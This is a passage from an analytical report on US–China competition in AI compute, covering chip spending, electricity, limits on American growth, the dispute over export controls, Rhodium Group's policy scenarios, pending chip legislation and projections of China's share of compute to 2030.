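For China, these totals cover cloud companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, but not state-owned telecom operators or local governments, which also build AI data centres. Chan also mentions a new $138 billion state venture capital fund, but AI-powered robots are just one of its targets, and venture capital seldom pays for data centres. The true spending gap is therefore narrower than nine to one, but public figures don't show by how much.

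Chinese investment also depends on US chip exports. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get chips, while Chan also blames a lack of capital. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports McGuire, at least for the largest companies. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $35 billion of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, about as much as Alibaba planned to invest over two years. Goldman assumed that the export controls would stay in force when it forecast that Chinese spending would barely grow. That forecast looks too low if companies can buy chips like these.

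When Chinese firms can't buy foreign chips, extra money adds little to China's compute in the short run. Huawei already sells every chip it makes, so larger data centre budgets would mostly raise prices. State money for chip and memory factories could do more, but it takes years to have an effect.

### Electricity

China can power new data centres much faster than the United States. Chan reports that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. In four years it has added as much capacity as the entire US grid has.

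Solar and wind farms produce far less than their capacity on average. If they run at 15 percent of capacity and the other new plants at 50 percent, China's 2025 additions supply about 120 gigawatts on average. The International Energy Agency, which Chan cites, expects all US data centres to use less than half as much in 2030 (426 terawatt-hours, or 49 gigawatts on average). But most of China's new power will go to factories, homes and vehicles.

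Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, but China has enough electricity to run them. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At the efficiency of the Ascend 910C, these chips would need 20 to 30 gigawatts, at most a quarter of what the generating capacity China added in 2025 supplies.

In the United States, developers wait for permits, grid connections and equipment such as transformers, and Chan says AI companies increasingly warn of an energy bottleneck. Local opposition is also growing. Rhodium Group notes that the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections amid a backlash against AI data centres.

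However, China can't turn cheap, plentiful power into compute without chips. For now, its electricity advantage helps mainly by making inefficient chips usable. That advantage would matter much more if a lack of power stalled the growth of American compute while Chinese chip production was rising.

### How long American growth can last

The world's stock of AI compute has grown about threefold a year. The United States probably can't sustain that rate on its own territory until 2030.

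Pilz and Khan's estimates imply that American data centres will hold about 15 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2026. At 2 kilowatts each, these need about 30 gigawatts. The table below assumes that the average chip becomes four times as efficient by 2030 and that all the chips run constantly.

| Yearly growth of compute in the US | Stock in 2030 as a multiple of 2026 | Power needed | Share of expected US electricity demand in 2030 |
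|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 81 | 610 GW | 112% |
| 2-fold | 16 | 120 GW | 22% |
| 1.6-fold | 6.6 | 49 GW | 9% |

Threefold annual growth would take more electricity than the International Energy Agency expects the whole country to use. Even if chips became ten times as efficient, it would take 45 percent of that electricity. The amount the agency forecasts for data centres would support growth of only about 1.6-fold a year, even if every data centre ran AI.

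The data-centre forecast may well be too low, since it seems to predate some of the recent growth. Companies can also build their own power plants or put data centres abroad, where American firms could still use them. But by this estimate, the trend would have to slow before 2030 even if the forecast were several times too low.

Money is another limit. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, which implies that threefold growth would require increases of at least 50 percent a year. If the four American hyperscalers increased their spending by 50 percent a year, it would rise from $650 billion in 2026 to about $3.3 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of the current US economy. Investors would have to provide much of this before they knew whether customers would pay for the extra compute.

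A financial slump would probably hurt US firms more than Chinese ones. US firms spend far more, and their growth depends on investors' confidence, while state support would cushion Chinese chipmakers. But it could also leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a stronger reason to lobby for exports to China.

Supplies of memory and packaging limit how fast Nvidia can grow. The Institute for Progress points out that making chips for China would use high-bandwidth memory, advanced wafers and packaging that could otherwise go to Blackwells. The American lead would then shrink, since China would gain chips and US customers would get fewer.

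### The dispute over export controls

McGuire, the Institute for Progress and Anthropic all want strict controls. McGuire argues that compute is the only part of AI in which the United States clearly leads, and that China matches or beats it in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He also warns that large chip sales would let Chinese cloud companies build data centres around the world and compete with American cloud companies.

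The Institute for Progress argues that selling American chips to China wouldn't slow its chip industry. Chinese makers can't meet demand at home, so imports would add to China's supply instead of replacing domestic chips. Beijing could also protect Huawei's market by telling companies to buy Chinese chips, whatever Washington did.

Anthropic's case depends more on timing. As Rhodium Group summarises it, the United States has a limited period in which to use its lead before AI systems can build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that process is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, the United States may want to slow its own development, but doing so would be too risky unless China slows down too.

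Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American compute. He also plays down recursive self-improvement as just another step in AI's normal development.

Chan's testimony supports part of Huang's argument. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41 percent. Chinese developers now work closely with Huawei and Cambricon to adapt their software. Chinese foundries aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, though commercial use is probably years away. Chan concludes that the controls slow China's AI development now but may speed up its chipmaking later.

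It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused. China set out in 2014 to lead every major segment of the chip industry by 2030, long before the United States restricted AI chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also count against Nvidia's argument. When Washington offered a better chip, Beijing kept most of the supply out to protect its own industry, as the Institute for Progress had said it could. Huang could reply that the controls had already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable. If so, loosening them now may do little to restore China's dependence.

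Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to the time frame. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, while the company's May 2026 paper is about 2028. Ding has studied how more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies spread, and found they took much longer to change economies and militaries. Electricity, for example, transformed militaries over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

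Ding argues that the drawbacks of the controls matter more, and the benefits less, if AI takes at least ten years to change national power. China would have time to build an independent supply of advanced chips, and the supply chain could shift beyond the reach of future controls. He adds that tighter controls would make it harder for China and the US to cooperate on AI safety.

Ding accepts that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development. Whether it is different is probably the most important disagreement in the debate, because a large American lead in 2027 matters a lot if the next two years are decisive, but much less if the outcome depends on who can make chips in 2036.

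### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's two scenarios run to 2030. In the transactional one, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through US hyperscalers. In the other, the United States enforces its rules on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

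| US policy | Chinese chip expansion | US-China gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute as a percentage of US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 times | 5 times | 20% |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 times | 3 times | 33% |
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 12 times | 17 times | 6% |
| Strict enforcement | Strong | 12 times | 5 times | 20% |

US policy and Chinese chipmaking affect China's 2030 share about equally. Moving from strict to transactional US policy raises the share by 13 or 14 percentage points, and so does moving from weak to strong expansion of Chinese chipmaking.

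If Huang is completely right, strict controls guarantee a strong Chinese expansion and a transactional policy guarantees a weak one. In that case, the table gives a fivefold gap in 2030 under either policy. If the controls affect Chinese chipmaking less than that, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030 than a transactional policy would.

But China's situation in 2030 can be very different at the same ratio. Under strict enforcement, China would have its own supply and could keep growing without American permission, whereas under the transactional policy, much of its compute would be American and Washington could threaten to cut it off. Huang and Ding are both concerned with this difference.

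Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and technology executives' changing influence in the White House to keep Washington from committing fully to either. It also argues that neither policy makes sense unless the government first stops smuggling and unregulated rentals.

### What is pending in Washington and Beijing

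Congress is moving towards strict enforcement. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A senior House Republican released the final text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

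The bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling. McGuire said it would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. That requirement would give the November rule on rentals a basis in law, making it harder for a president to trade away.

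Another part of the bill, the MATCH Act, could matter more by 2030 because it covers chipmaking equipment. It would push US allies to restrict more sales to China. McGuire says lawmakers softened it, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that China can currently buy. If the ban works, it makes a weak Chinese expansion more likely.

China has threatened to respond but has not yet done so. On 17 November, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted with the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

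A week later, China extended a suspension of its own export restrictions. Its limits on sending certain critical minerals to the United States are now on hold until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). A separate suspension covering some rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology ends on 10 January, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

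Both dates fall before 17 February, when the grace period for existing rentals to Chinese companies ends. The Chinese government can therefore let its restrictions return, or threaten to, while American officials are still deciding which rentals to license.

### When the share would rise, stay level or fall

China would have 38 to 51 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 if the United States cut it off from all foreign chips but Huawei still reached Epoch AI's optimistic output for that year. This assumes that Huawei's output grows by the same factor each year and that other Chinese makers produce half as much as Huawei. The total includes the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2026, which is 8 percent of the roughly 37 million that American users have at the same date.

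| Yearly growth of American compute | Chinese compute as a percentage of American, end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 16–21% |
| 2-fold | 6–9% |
| 3-fold | 1–2% |

Even if China's chipmaking were very successful, its share would only hold steady if American compute doubled every year. Its share would rise if shortages of power or money held American growth below that rate, and China would lose most of its share if American compute kept growing at its recent, faster rate.

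If China's chipmaking is weak, it falls behind in every row. If its output stayed at the 2026 level, it would have about 8 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 3 percent of the American amount even in the slowest-growth case. Meeting its official 2030 target of about 10 million would give it 4 percent.

In Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, access to foreign chips improves China's position by 2030 even if Chinese chipmakers expand production less than expected. That access depends on US permission, which a later president or Congress could withdraw.

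If Washington enforces the remote-access rule, the share of compute that Chinese developers can use will probably fall in 2027, because rentals can end within months, while new memory factories take years to build. For the share to be higher in 2030 than in 2026, at least two of three things would probably have to happen: China substantially expands its own chipmaking, China keeps its access to American chips, and growth in American compute slows markedly.
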